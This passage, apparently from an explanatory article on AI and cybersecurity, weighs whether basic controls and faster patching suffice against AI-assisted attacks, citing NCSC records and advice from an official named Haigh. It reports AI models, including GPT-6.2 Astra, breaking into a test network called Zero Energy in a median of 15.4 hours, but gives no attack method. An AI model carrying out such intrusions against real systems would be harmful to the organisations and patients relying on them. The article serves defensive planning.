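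The model leaves out several important factors. Developers keep adding code, which brings new flaws. The two sides may also use similar AI models and find the same flaws, which helps whoever searches first. And attackers do not need a software flaw if they can trick an employee. RUSI, a British defence research institute, expects that if both sides have comparable tools for finding flaws, the advantage will shift to areas where people still add something, such as niche skills, insiders and operations against physical equipment. For an organisation that has fixed its software well, a dishonest employee may become the largest remaining risk.

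### Are sound basics enough?

Many officials and security professionals think organisations mainly need to do what they should have done years ago. The NCSC's records support this view, because most incidents at large organisations still began in familiar ways, such as phishing and flaws in public-facing applications. The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* reports that the November warning followed attacks that had exposed weak IT systems at European supermarkets. Haigh acknowledged that his steps were not new and that the necessary tools and standards already existed. An organisation that still has default passwords on its servers would gain little from planning for future AI models before changing them.

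The usual reply is that the attackers in those records had no reason to try anything harder, so the figures show which methods were sufficient up to August 2026, not what attackers could do if those methods stopped working. Two models also got through Zero Energy's defences, even though it had many of the recommended controls. But the network had no team to respond to alarms, lacked one important Windows protection and was behind on updates, which weakens the reply. A company that followed all of Haigh's advice would have had the team and the updates, though not necessarily the Windows protection.

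Basic security measures have become harder to carry out. Patching within three weeks used to be normal for a US government agency, and the NCSC now asks for patching within hours. Monitoring during office hours may have been adequate when an intrusion took weeks, but GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours. A small firm that keeps its data with a large cloud provider can leave much of this work to the provider, but a hospital with scanners that no longer receive updates has to isolate or replace them. That may take longer than the availability lag, so the hospital has to start before the next model arrives.
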